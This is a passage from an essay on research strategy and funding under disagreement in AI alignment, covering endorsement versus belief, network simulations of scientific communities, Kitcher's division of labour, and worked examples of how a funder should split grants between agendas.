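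It is irrational to believe a theory you think is probably false, but it can be rational to endorse it, because some reasons for endorsing a theory aren't evidence that it's true. For example, the theory may be easy to test, suggest new experiments or have too few people working on it. Neglect is, if anything, a reason to doubt a theory, but it can also mean that the field would learn a lot from one more person's work.

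A researcher's talents, equipment, contacts and enthusiasm also count, because they affect how much she can contribute. Fleisher excludes benefits that a field's own standards would not recognise. For example, working on one theory might put you in a lab near a good sandwich shop, and you might think better after eating. The sandwiches might help you find the truth, but they are not a scientific reason to endorse the theory. By the same standard, access to a large computing cluster can be a reason to endorse an alignment agenda that needs large experiments, but a higher salary is only a practical reason to take the job.

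Fleisher proposes that researchers endorse the theory with the highest expected value, and he counts more than truth as valuable. One component is the researcher's marginal contribution, an idea he takes from work by Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens on how scientists should divide their labour. If s(n) is a project's chance of success with n researchers, the next person to join contributes

m(n) = s(n + 1) − s(n)

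Another component is inertia. Once a researcher has endorsed a theory, it becomes more valuable to her, so she doesn't drop a costly programme at the first bad result.

None of this affects what she should believe. A researcher who has 40% credence in an agenda and learns that a peer has 10% can move to 25%, the average of the two, and carry on with the same experiments. Fleisher uses this point in *How to Endorse Conciliationism* to answer the charge that conciliationism defeats itself, since its supporters can lose confidence in it and still defend it.

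Endorsement applies only within research. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher says that people do better to follow their beliefs and credences when they bet, do engineering or advise on public policy. An alignment researcher may therefore assume in her papers that a monitoring method would catch a deceptive model. But if her company asks whether to release a model that depends on the method, she should base her answer on her 25% credence that it would work.

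### Why scientists hear different advice

Epistemologists usually tell people who disagree with a peer to become less confident, while philosophers of science often defend scientists who hold firm. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, examine this conflict through a dispute from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led Imperial College's response team, had roughly the same data but disagreed about how deadly the virus was and whether strict measures would prevent many deaths in the long run. Neither gave way, though each could see that the other was well qualified.

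Cocchiaro and Trpin think the advice differs because people have different kinds of disagreement in mind. Everyday disagreements tend to be like that of two friends who disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover. They won't get any more evidence, so each should become less sure. Scientific disagreements tend to be more like that of two teams with rival explanations of a rare disease. Both teams can run more studies, and if they agreed now they might settle on the wrong explanation.

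Cocchiaro and Trpin offer four considerations rather than a rule. Holding firm makes more sense when new evidence is likely to arrive, and when the field gains from having people test different ideas. Urgency can favour either holding firm or giving way, because both delay and error may do serious harm. Scientists' values, such as caution or a commitment to individual freedom, also influence whether they hold firm, though values may make doing so only practically rational. They conclude that Giesecke and Ferguson may well have been rational to keep their views. But they also cite studies finding that stricter measures would have reduced the human toll in Sweden, so holding on to a view can do harm when a government acts on it.

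Researchers who disagree about whether an interpretability tool will find hidden goals in next year's models can expect evidence soon, so they have good reason to keep testing their own ideas. Researchers who disagree about the odds of catastrophe have more reason to move toward each other's estimates, because they can't expect decisive evidence and governments may act on their answers.

The two kinds of advice conflict partly because people confuse believing a theory with investigating it. Justin, Šešelja and colleagues (2025), in *The Mix Matters*, point out that defenders of steadfast scientists often praise them for uncovering new evidence and scrutinising old assumptions. Scientists can do both while suspending judgment. Philosophers distinguish norms of belief from rules about how to investigate, which they call zetetic norms or norms of inquiry. A scientist can then follow the norms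 of belief by moving toward her peers' views, while still pursuing her own research under the norms of inquiry. Fleisher, in *Epistemic Practices*, also argues that the two sets of norms only appear to conflict, since both belong to the same social practices.

### How a community can abandon the better method

The best-known argument that scientists can agree too soon comes from a computer simulation that Zollman (2007) used in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* to study how much scientists should know about one another's results. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) compares the scientists' problem to choosing between two arms of a slot machine. One arm stands for an old method whose success rate everyone knows, and the other for a new method that in fact succeeds slightly more often.

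1. Each researcher starts with a random credence that the new method is better.
2. Those above 50% try the new method many times. The others use the old one and learn nothing new.
3. Researchers share their results with their neighbours in a network.
4. Each researcher updates by Bayes' rule on all the results she has seen.
5. They repeat this until everyone has abandoned the new method or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

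Justin and colleagues, following Zollman's later work, suppose that the old method works 50% of the time, the new one works 50.1% of the time, and each experiment consists of 1,000 trials. In about 46% of experiments, the new method will then succeed fewer than 500 times and look worse than the old one.

The table shows four researchers going through one unlucky round. They think the new method works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, so each success multiplies the odds that it is better by 501/499, and each failure divides them by the same amount. The researchers sit in a ring in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan, with Dan next to Ana.

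| Researcher | Starting credence | Successes in 1,000 trials | Credence if all four share results | Credence in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | Uses the old method | 34% | 35% |
| Ben | 52% | 480 | 45% | 46% |
| Cleo | 53% | 490 | 46% | 46% |
| Dan | 55% | 495 | 48% | 52% |

When all four share their results, each one's confidence in the new method falls below 50%, and they all go back to the old method. They never discover their mistake, because nobody is testing the new method any more. In the ring, Dan doesn't hear about Ben's bad result, so he stays at 52% and keeps testing. Over time his results should average 501 successes, which can lead Ana and Cleo to test the new method again. The bad luck in this example isn't rare, since three experiments will do at least this badly in total about one time in twelve.

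Zollman found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, but it also takes longer to reach an answer.

Later work greatly weakened the case for communicating less. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that the benefit isn't robust when the parameters change, and questioned whether such models can inform real communities. The parameters probably matter because they affect how often an experiment misleads. If the new method worked 51% of the time, only about 25% of experiments would make it look worse than the old one, and if it worked 60% of the time, almost none would. When a single experiment usually gives the right answer, keeping results from colleagues mostly slows them down. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that whatever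 keeps a field diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

### Agreeing without running the same experiment

In Zollman's model, researchers see one another's results but not their credences. Justin and colleagues built a version in which researchers see both. After updating on everyone's results, steadfast researchers ignore their colleagues' credences, while conciliatory ones average them with their own. In a variant, conciliatory researchers keep their estimates but hold them less firmly, so new evidence moves them more. The groups have 3 to 12 members, and every member shares results with all the others. Justin and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times, for 10,000 rounds per run.

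The "mix" in the study's title refers to combining one norm of belief with one norm of inquiry. No group in the study included both steadfast and conciliatory researchers. The study used three different rules for choosing which method to test.

| Rule for choosing a method | Which groups found the better method more often |
|---|---|
| Always test the method you think is better | Steadfast groups, by a significant margin |
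| Do the same, but with a 0.5% chance each round of testing the other method | No difference |
| Switch only after the other method has looked better for ten rounds | Steadfast groups, though both kinds did better than when they always followed their credences |

Under the first rule, conciliatory researchers all hold the same opinion and therefore all test the same method. If early results mislead them, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. A little random exploration eliminates this disadvantage, and a long enough delay before switching nearly eliminates it. With a delay of 50 rounds, steadfast groups of ten found the better method in 95.7% of runs and conciliatory groups in 93.1%.

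In these simulations, agreement does harm mainly when it makes everyone run the same experiment. Justin and colleagues didn't simulate endorsement, but it should help because it lets people who share a credence choose different work based on their talents or on which agendas others have neglected.

A researcher who works on one agenda should still tell colleagues how likely she thinks its rivals are. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated scientists who considered two theories of combustion at once, one in which burning releases a substance called phlogiston and one in which it takes up oxygen. Eight scientists measured how much gas a burning material absorbed, which the simulated theories predicted identically, and eight measured its change in mass, where the predictions differed. When the scientists shared only what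 they expected under each theory, those measuring gas came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen, the theory that matched the simulated world. Sharing those preferences would also have spread a mistake if the scientists measuring mass had been misled instead.

### What carries over to alignment

In all these simulations, a researcher who keeps testing a method gradually learns how well it works. But alignment researchers get that feedback only on today's models, not on the more capable systems that worry them most.

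This matters a great deal if today's results are misleading. Suppose a training method removes bad behaviour from current models but would fail on superintelligent ones, while a theoretical approach has produced no results yet but would work later. Every new experiment would make the field more confident in the training method. Sharing fewer results wouldn't help, because each isolated group would see the same misleading pattern. Steadfastness would help only if some people already favoured the theoretical approach and kept working on it without encouraging results.

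The simulated researchers also have far more time than real ones. When each researcher has a 0.5% chance of exploring per round, a group of ten tests the less popular method about once every 20 rounds. If an alignment experiment takes three months, that is once every five years, which may be too slow to be useful. Simulated researchers can also fail thousands of times without harm, whereas Yudkowsky's main worry is that nobody survives the first critical failure.

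Whether or not these assumptions hold, if everybody leaves an agenda, nobody produces further evidence about it. Christiano considered MIRI's failure to find a theory of capable agents weak evidence, and it will remain weak if everyone who doubts the approach works on something else. Someone who gives such an agenda a 20% chance of working therefore has a reason to join it, although the simulations can't measure how strong that reason is.

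### Motivated reasoning, self-deception and lost years

Fleisher counts liking a theory as a legitimate reason for a researcher to endorse it, because people work harder on what they like. But liking a theory is a bad reason to believe it, and critics can fairly doubt that many people will keep endorsement separate from belief. An alignment researcher's job, friends and reputation may all depend on her agenda, which gives her an incentive to become more confident in it.

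Fleisher replies to a related complaint, that academics publish claims they don't believe. He suspects that requiring belief would make this worse by giving people a motive to convince themselves. That seems right, and it applies to alignment jobs too. If an employer hires only people who believe in its agenda, applicants will try to believe in it. Even without that requirement, researchers have other motives to believe in their agendas. A researcher could write down her credence in her agenda every six months, along with the results that changed it. If her credence has risen at every review while outsiders who saw the same results haven't changed theirs, she should suspect her motives.

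Readers can also be misled. A funder who reads that interpretability "will catch deceptive models" may not know whether the writer believes it. Fleisher distinguishes statements that report evidence, which readers should be able to take on trust, from statements that advocate a controversial theory, which readers expect others to dispute. He admits that people can confuse the two, particularly when a text reaches an unintended audience. This is a bigger problem in alignment than in academic philosophy, because funders and journalists read the forums where researchers argue. Researchers can reduce the confusion by stating next to a claim how confident they are in it.

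Inertia could also become an excuse for never leaving. Fleisher wants commitment to survive "even significant drops" in probability, but he doesn't say how large a drop should end it. The third rule in Justin and colleagues' simulation suggests a remedy. Under it, the simulated researchers tolerate bad results but count them, and switch when the count reaches a limit. A newcomer who writes down in advance what would make her leave could include such a limit, for example a rival method doing better on three consecutive tests she had agreed were fair. This would protect her from giving up too early and from deceiving herself later, though only about questions that such tests can answer.

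Researchers also risk spending their careers on a bad bet. Fleisher admires Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who went against the consensus in pursuing the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, and were right. People remember such cases because they ended well. Cocchiaro and Trpin mention Joseph Priestley, who wrongly defended phlogiston against strong evidence, though his stubbornness may have helped chemistry.

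The objection is weaker if no agenda is more likely than not to succeed, which is what Christiano thinks of current approaches to controlling a superintelligence. In that case, someone who refused to work on any agenda she thought would probably fail couldn't do alignment work. A researcher also loses less when an agenda fails if her skills are useful elsewhere, as experience training and testing models usually is. Fleisher says that taking such a risk is courageous only when the chance of success is high enough to justify it, so he wouldn't praise someone who spent ten years acquiring skills useful only for an agenda with a 1% chance of success.

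### A newcomer with credences of 30% and 20%

Suppose that, after taking other people's opinions into account, a newcomer thinks scalable oversight has a 30% chance of being able to make superhuman systems safe, and interpretability a 20% chance. She is a competent engineer, but her best work has been taking small networks apart to see how they compute an answer, which she enjoys.

If she asks only which agenda is more likely to work, she will choose oversight. Fleisher would have her ask where she would add more. Suppose that if oversight can work, her joining would raise its chance of succeeding by one in 10,000, and that her skills would make the figure for interpretability two in 10,000. Multiplying by her credences gives

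Oversight: 30% × 1/10,000 = 3 in 100,000

Interpretability: 20% × 2/10,000 = 4 in 100,000

So she should join interpretability. Despite her lower credence in that agenda, it is the better choice as long as she would contribute more than one and a half times as much there as she would to oversight. This threshold rises quickly as the gap between her credences grows.

| Credence in oversight | Credence in interpretability | How much more she must contribute to interpretability |
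|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 1.5 times as much |
| 30% | 15% | 2 times as much |
| 35% | 10% | 3.5 times as much |
| 30% | 1% | 30 times as much |

Personal fit can therefore easily outweigh a moderate difference in credence, but it will seldom justify choosing an agenda that she thinks is almost hopeless. The number of people already working on each agenda matters too. If oversight teams are turning away good applicants, someone just as useful would probably fill the position without her, so she would add less by joining.

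She can test her fit much faster than she can test either threat model. Three months on each kind of project would show her how many experiments she finishes and whether other people build on them. She should also ask her supervisors for their estimates, because she is likely to overrate herself at work she enjoys. If they think she would be only 1.2 times as useful in interpretability as in oversight, oversight is the better choice.

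The calculation assumes that a failed agenda does no harm beyond wasting time. If interpretability tools could give a company false confidence in a dangerous model, she would have to subtract the expected harm. She would have to do the same for oversight if work on it also made AI systems more powerful.

Suppose she joins interpretability, and two years later new results lower her estimate of the chance that it will work from 20% to 15%, while her estimate for oversight stays at 30%. She now needs to be more than twice as useful in interpretability to justify staying. She may well be, because two years of practice have made her better at it, and that is a good reason to stay. She should not count the time already spent as a reason in itself. If a government official asks her which agenda is more likely to work, she should still say oversight.

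## When disagreement is a reason to spread funding

The newcomer with credences of 30% and 20% had to pick one agenda, but a funder can pay for both. Disagreement among experts about which agenda will work can change a funder's credences, but it doesn't by itself justify dividing her money among their favourites. Whether she should divide it depends on how much good the next dollar does in each agenda.

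### Kitcher's planner

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a ruler who decides what every scientist works on. In his example, the evidence one morning in 1787 favours the phlogiston theory of combustion over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 51% to 49%, and at noon an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. If chemists always work on the better-supported theory, they all change sides within days. The ruler would want some of them to stay with the weaker theory, because a gap of two percentage points is a poor reason to abandon it.

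Kitcher works out the best division for a simpler problem. A community of N chemists wants to find the structure of a molecule, and they can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. If n chemists use a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance it would have with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. Each extra chemist adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, which keeps the algebra short. The ruler should then assign this many chemists to the first method:

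n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If the answer is larger than N, everyone should use the first method. Otherwise the ruler should divide the chemists between the two methods, even if they all agree about which is more promising. Dividing them is more likely to be right when there are many chemists, both methods respond quickly to effort, and the methods have similar prospects.

### Ten million dollars and two agendas

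A funder faces the same problem with dollars instead of chemists. Suppose she has $10M, and exactly one of two threat models is true. Agenda A helps only if threat model A is true, and agenda B only if threat model B is. If an agenda's threat model is true, spending x million dollars on it gives it a 1 − e^(−x/5) chance of success. The first million therefore adds 18 percentage points, and the tenth adds only 3.

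If the funder's credence in A is 60%, she should keep moving money until the last dollar does equal good in both agendas. With a million in A, that means

0.6e^(−a/5) = 0.4e^(−(10 − a)/5)

which gives about $6.0M for A and $4.0M for B. Kitcher's formula gives the same answer with k = 1/5 and N = 10. The table shows how the best division changes with her credence.

| Credence in A | Best division (A and B) | Chance of success | Chance with everything in A |
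|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.0M and $5.0M | 63% | 43% |
| 60% | $6.0M and $4.0M | 64% | 52% |
| 70% | $7.1M and $2.9M | 66% | 61% |
| 80% | $8.5M and $1.5M | 71% | 69% |
| 90% | $10M and nothing | 78% | 78% |

When her credence in A is 60%, the division happens to match her credences, but it won't always. Once her credence in A passes 88%, B should get nothing, because even the first dollar given to B would do less good in expectation than the last dollar given to A.

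With constant returns, she would divide the money only if her credence was exactly 50%. Suppose every million bought 8 percentage points, however much she had already spent. At 60%, each million would be worth 4.8 points in A and 3.2 in B, so she should give everything to A, just as she should at 90%.

Now suppose a funder with 90% credence in A meets a peer with 30%. If she averages their credences, she moves to 60%. By her new estimate, keeping all her money in A would give her a 52% chance of success, and moving $4M to B raises it to 64%. The disagreement changes her portfolio by changing her credence, and only because returns diminish.

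Other disagreements would leave the portfolio unchanged or even concentrate it. A funder whose confidence in A falls from 99% to 90% should still give everything to A. One who starts at 50% and averages her view with a peer's 90% should concentrate her funding more, giving A $7.1M instead of $5M.

The split also depends on the size of the budget. A funder with 90% credence in A should start funding B once her budget passes about $11M. With $50M, she should give B $19.5M, even though she thinks B is probably useless. A donor with 60% credence in A and less than $2M should give everything to A. These figures assume that nobody else is funding either agenda.

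### What other funders have already paid for

Suppose other funders have already put $8M into A and $2M into B. For someone with a credence of 60% in A, the value of the next dollar is proportional to

A: 0.6e^(−8/5) ≈ 0.12

B: 0.4e^(−2/5) ≈ 0.27

The next dollar does more than twice as much good in agenda B, even though the funder thinks B is less likely to help than A. Anyone whose credence in A is below 77% should give that dollar to B.

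If she has $10M to add, she should give $3M to A and $7M to B, bringing the totals to about $11M and $9M. Even a funder at 90%, who would have given B nothing as the only funder, should give it $2.5M. The field's portfolio is what matters, so an individual funder's grants can look lopsided when they are filling a gap.

Funders can also give too much to an option that is short of money. Two funders who each favor A at 60% and have $10M might see the same shortage in B and each give it $7M. The totals would then be $14M for A and $16M for B, when the best division of $30M is $16M for A and $14M for B. The funders can avoid this by telling each other their plans, or by using something like the S-process, which allocates money based on several evaluators' estimates of marginal value.

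Kitcher shows that scientists who care only about winning a prize may divide themselves among methods nearly as well as a central planner would, because each has a smaller chance of winning with a crowded method. But alignment researchers face other incentives. One contributor to the discussion of *A rocket interpretability analogy* thinks interpretability is popular because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, while many directions that could help with superintelligence offer neither. If so, a funder can't assume that a neglected agenda will attract researchers just because it is neglected.

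A funder with $10M is small by the field's current standards. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36M grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). A grant that large can change the marginal return on funding a whole agenda. So before a smaller funder funds her favourite agenda, she should find out whether the largest funder already favours it.

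Many of the other funders could also lose their money at the same time. Stan's article from September 2026 describes a wave of further donations that depended on AI companies going public, which Anthropic had done by late November. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value. He suspects that some of the field's largest donors, besides the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation, have much of their wealth tied to AI. An agenda with five such donors is less secure than it looks. One of the people Chen consulted replied that money for safety might be worth much less after a crash, since AI would presumably be advancing more slowly. That is a fair point about urgency, but research groups would still have salaries to pay. A donor whose wealth comes from elsewhere could do a lot of good by keeping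 some money in reserve for a crash.

### Paying to find out which agenda works

So far the funder has spent all her money at once. If she can spend some of it on learning which agenda to back, she may have another reason to fund more than one.

Suppose an experiment could tell the funder who is 60% confident in A, with certainty, which threat model was true. If it cost $1M, she could put the remaining $9M into the right agenda, raising her chance of success from 64% to 83%. The experiment would be worth buying at any price up to $4.9M. An experiment that gave the right answer 80% of the time would still be worth buying for $1M, because it would raise her chance to 68%. The funder who is 90% confident in A shouldn't buy this second experiment, because it would lower her chance of success from 78% to 76%. Even a result in favour of B would leave her 69% confident in A.

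Kitcher has a model of this too, in which scientists choose between two theories with probabilities q₁ and q₂. If they all work on the true theory, they gain u₁, and if they all work on the false one, they lose the same amount. If they divide, they may find out which theory is true, which is worth a smaller amount, u₂. Let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. With enough scientists to give both theories a proper trial, dividing is better when

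pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

If p = 0.8 and u₂ is half of u₁, the left side is 0.4u₁. The scientists should divide at 60% and 40%, where the right side is 0.2u₁, but not at 90% and 10%, where it is 0.8u₁.

Kitcher assumes that a theory which overcomes all its problems is correct, though he calls this assumption very optimistic. Alignment researchers can't assume the same about their agendas, because success on today's models may not carry over to a superintelligence. Everyone could therefore end up backing the wrong agenda, even after a fair comparison.

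A funder can still learn whether an agenda is making progress on its own terms. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks and now chooses problems that bear directly on making AGI go well, measuring its progress by experiment. The team was disappointed by how little the ambitious work had achieved, both its own and other people's. The post also reports that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that matter in today's models. Nobody could have learned this without first paying people to try the ambitious approach.

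Researchers also disagree about what counts as progress. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if a team asks both whether a method improved some measurement and whether it taught them anything about the model, the first question tends to displace the second. Interpretability methods take extra work because they look inside the model. If they are kept only when they outperform simpler methods that don't look inside, work aimed at understanding will disappear. A funder who pays for ambitious research to learn about it should therefore agree with the researchers beforehand on what would count as learning something, apart from any benchmark score.

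### Risk aversion and worldview diversification

Karnofsky argues in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that foundations don't share investors' reason for spreading their money, which is fear of ruin. An investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, while nothing especially terrible happens to a foundation whose grants achieve nothing. He wanted Open Philanthropy to be risk neutral, meaning that it would accept a high chance of failure in return for a large enough expected benefit.

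Ordinary risk aversion makes no difference in the example with two agendas. The money either prevents a catastrophe or doesn't, so even a cautious funder should want the highest chance of preventing it. But she may worry that her credences are unreliable. Dividing the money evenly gives her a 63% chance of success whichever threat model is true, whereas putting everything into A gives her an 86% chance if A's threat model is true and no chance otherwise. If her credence in A's threat model is 60%, an even division lowers her estimated chance of success by less than one percentage point compared with the best division. If it is 90%, the loss is almost 15 points. So a funder who is already unsure gives up little by dividing the money evenly, but a confident one has to decide how much she trusts her confidence.

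Karnofsky nevertheless defends spreading money, which he calls worldview diversification. He defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving, such as the belief that chickens matter morally or that most of our impact is on the distant future. He recommends that a funder put substantial resources behind each worldview she finds highly plausible, provided that she is very uncertain which is best and that returns diminish strongly within each.

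Karnofsky's main argument is about expected value. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one unit of money does five units of good in the best and one in each of the others. Suppose also that putting ten times as much money into any one of them does only twice as much good. Ten units of money spread evenly then do 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while ten units in the best worldview do 2 × 5 = 10. Concentrating would do more good if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepts that a worldview with returns orders of magnitude higher would probably outweigh the effect of diminishing returns. For the same reasons, he doesn't recommend diversification to people who are highly confident in one cause, or to an individual giving even $100,000 a year.

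This argument applies to alignment agendas without much change, and the calculation with $10M is a version of it. His second argument doesn't transfer so well. He imagines people with different values who make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will spend some of it on the others' causes. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to share the winnings. (Good Ventures is the foundation that Open Philanthropy advised.)

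Such an agreement makes sense between someone who cares about chickens and someone who doesn't, because no evidence will settle the matter. Maya and Leo, the two researchers who disagreed about deception, both want to prevent the same catastrophe, so a funder can compare their agendas by how much each lowers the chance of it. Fairness between values matters more for questions such as how long people should wait for AI's benefits in exchange for some gain in safety.

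Karnofsky also gives practical reasons to spread funding. A funder who keeps experienced staff in several areas can expand quickly in any of them if she changes her mind, and the same holds for alignment agendas. Spreading her funding also helps her judge her own record. If she backs ten independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, she has a 65% chance of at least one success, so ten failures would suggest she was choosing badly. This second benefit is small in alignment, because the successes that matter most won't be visible until much stronger systems exist.

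In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy proposed putting the idea into practice by dividing its money into "buckets", each with its own standards for grants, and treating them where appropriate as agents that could make deals with one another. It wanted the shares to depend partly on the opportunities available, so that a worldview with outstanding ones would get more. It expected buckets focused on the long-term future to receive at least half of the money. When Karnofsky left in 2024, Open Philanthropy still listed worldview diversification among the ideas central to its work, although it credited him with leading it to put much more weight on global catastrophic risks.

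Buckets have drawbacks when a common measure is available. In the example where other funders have spent $8M and $2M, a bucket reserved for A would keep funding A at a return of 0.12 while B offered 0.27. Deals between buckets would partly correct this, but a funder who can compare the returns directly doesn't need them. The shares also depend on how she counts schools of thought. If one camp splits into two schools over a detail and each gets a bucket, the camp's total share grows without any new evidence in its favour. Weighting the buckets by credence prevents that, but it brings back the difficult judgments that buckets were supposed to make less important.

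### Agendas that are too small, or fail together

Returns on funding can increase before they diminish. A theory group may achieve almost nothing until it has enough people to check and extend each other's work. Kitcher allows for this with a second curve, on which a method's prospects grow slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

Suppose each agenda follows that curve and needs $20M to reach its full potential. Under Kitcher's formula, $x million then buys a success chance of 3(x/20)² − 2(x/20)³ if the agenda's threat model is true. A funder with $10M and 60% credence in A's threat model has a 30% chance of success if she gives it all to A. If she divides the money 6 to 4 as before, her chance falls to 17%, because neither agenda gets far enough to be of much use.

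On this curve, neglect can be a reason not to fund an agenda. If other funders have put $8M into A and $2M into B, the next dollar does four times as much good in A. Funders considering an agenda with little money therefore need to ask whether its easiest opportunities have been taken or it hasn't yet reached a workable size.

Kitcher notices that a community can get stuck in this way, with everyone using one method because a researcher who switched to the other alone would achieve nothing. His remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group to the other method at once. A large funder can do something similar by paying for a complete team from the start. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* called on founders to launch ambitious safety initiatives on critical problems "that no one owns".

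A portfolio of many agendas can still depend on a single assumption. Suppose a funder backs three agendas, each with a 30% chance of working. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 66%. But suppose all three depend on the assumption that experiments on weak systems teach us about strong ones, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda independently has a 60% chance of working, and if it is false, none of them works. Each agenda still has a 30% chance overall, but the probability that at least one works falls to 47%. Adding more agendas that depend on the same assumption can never raise it above 50%.

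A fourth agenda of the same kind would raise the probability by about 2 points. An agenda that doesn't depend on the assumption would raise it by about 5 points, even if its chance of working were only 10%. Scalable oversight, interpretability and tests on model organisms all depend to some extent on lessons from weak systems carrying over to stronger ones. A treaty to halt development depends mostly on politics. So a funder who writes down what each agenda assumes may find that a long shot with different assumptions adds more than another promising project like those she already supports.

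### Did interpretability cost the field too much?

In May 2026, the interpretability researcher Dan Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that he wished the typical safety researcher would choose more ambitious problems. He thanked people who had taken risks on directions that hadn't worked out, or hadn't yet, and thought that jobs and funding discouraged such work.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that he couldn't tell whether he agreed without knowing which directions Braun meant. He was glad people had bet on the theoretical work of ARC, the Alignment Research Center that Christiano founded. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks, "was probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because of what its researchers could have done instead. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse, and wished researchers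 had turned to the pragmatic approach earlier or been more careful in claiming progress.

Braun's examples of ambitious research with high expected value were some interpretability work, the theory of deep learning, agent foundations (the mathematical theory MIRI used to pursue) and Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI. He guessed that he favored ambitious over incremental work more strongly than Shlegeris did. He said all these directions get some funding. But ambitious proposals seldom have good short-term milestones, so grantmakers find them hard to evaluate, and he thought a greater variety of funders would help.

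Shlegeris's argument is about people, which an example in dollars can obscure. Suppose a grant to interpretability hires ten researchers, each of whom adds one unit of value there but would add two in oversight. If none of them would otherwise have worked on safety, the field gains ten units. If six would otherwise have worked in oversight, the field gains ten units but loses twelve. The grant does net harm if more than five of the ten would otherwise have worked in oversight, even though all ten do useful work.

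Nobody in the exchange estimated that number. Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, and some of them may have come to safety only because they were attracted to interpretability's puzzles. Shlegeris has relevant experience, since he was leading Redwood's interpretability research when he appeared on the Clearer Thinking podcast. He also helps run an organisation that recruits from the same pool of people, which gives him a reason to notice when they go elsewhere.

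People who value interpretability can accept part of his complaint. In a comment on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, one defender calls interpretability the clearest best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, but agrees that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it. The first fifty people in an agenda may contribute far more than the next fifty. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that sceptics who would rather wait and see whether AI needs deeper analysis should still hope that somebody else pursues it. Both remarks are about how many people should work on interpretability, and are compatible with almost any view about whether the field was right to start it.

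How much a past mistake matters also depends on how easily people can move to other work. Kitcher's ruler reassigns chemists at will, but Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, stresses that moving scientists from one method to another is hard, which makes careful training and recruitment important. Interpretability researchers may be able to move more easily than most, since the Google DeepMind team found that their skills and tools transfer well to neglected problems outside the classic version of their field. For a funder worried about crowding, the cheapest option is to steer newcomers by paying for training places in agendas that are short of people.

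### When one camp thinks the work is harmful

An agenda that fails wastes money, but some agendas could make things worse. For example, understanding neural networks better might help companies build more powerful ones. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved may see a treaty to halt AI as a serious loss to the world, while someone at MIRI may think safety research that reassures the public makes a halt less likely.

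Suppose the next million dollars in B raises the chance of success by g if threat model B is true, but lowers it by h if A is true. With a credence of p in A, the grant does more good than harm if

(1 − p)g > ph

At a credence of 60% in A, the harm has to be less than two-thirds of the benefit. At 90% it has to be less than a ninth. Even then, A might be a better use of the money. If the next million in A would raise the chance of success by g_A when A is true, B is the better choice only if

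(1 − p)g − ph > pg_A

In the example with $8M in A and $2M in B, the next dollar to B gains 13.4 percentage points per million if B is true, while the next dollar to A gains 4.0 points per million if A is true. At 60% credence in A, B is still the better choice if funding it does less than 4.9 points of harm per million when A is true.

Disagreement can therefore be a reason to stop funding something. Suppose project B would do as much harm if view A is right as it would do good if view B is right. An enthusiast for B who has only 20% credence in A expects her grant to do good. If she then averages her credence with that of a peer who has 95% credence in A, she ends up at 57.5% and expects the same grant to do more harm than good. If a funder tries to please both camps by funding both of their projects, the projects may also undo each other.

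The danger grows when many funders can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that if several people can each take some action, and each goes ahead whenever they judge it good, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose five funders consider a harmful project, and each independently has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one funds it is 67%. If they agreed to follow the majority, the chance would be 6%.

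Giving every funder a veto would be a poor solution. If each also has a 20% chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one, a good project would get past all five funders only 33% of the time. It would win a majority vote 94% of the time. For projects that can do little harm, even voting is unnecessary, because the field gains when any one funder spots an opportunity that the others missed.

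A funder who finds a neglected agenda should therefore ask why nobody else has paid for it. Suppose she is one of five funders, each of whom independently judges whether a project is good or harmful and is right 80% of the time. She starts out thinking the two are equally likely. If she then judges the project good but learns that the other four judged it harmful, the odds are 64 to 1 that it is harmful. If the other four instead ran out of money or never read the proposal, the lack of other funding is no evidence against the project and may make her grant more valuable.

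## How grantmaking procedures handle disagreement

A funder who wants to support several agendas still has to turn her advisers' conflicting opinions into grants. She can employ one team and let its leaders settle the arguments. She can have several people score every proposal and fund the ones with the highest averages. Or she can give each adviser part of the budget to spend without the others' agreement. AI safety funders use all three procedures, which can turn the same opinions into quite different grants.

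### Two recommenders and three projects

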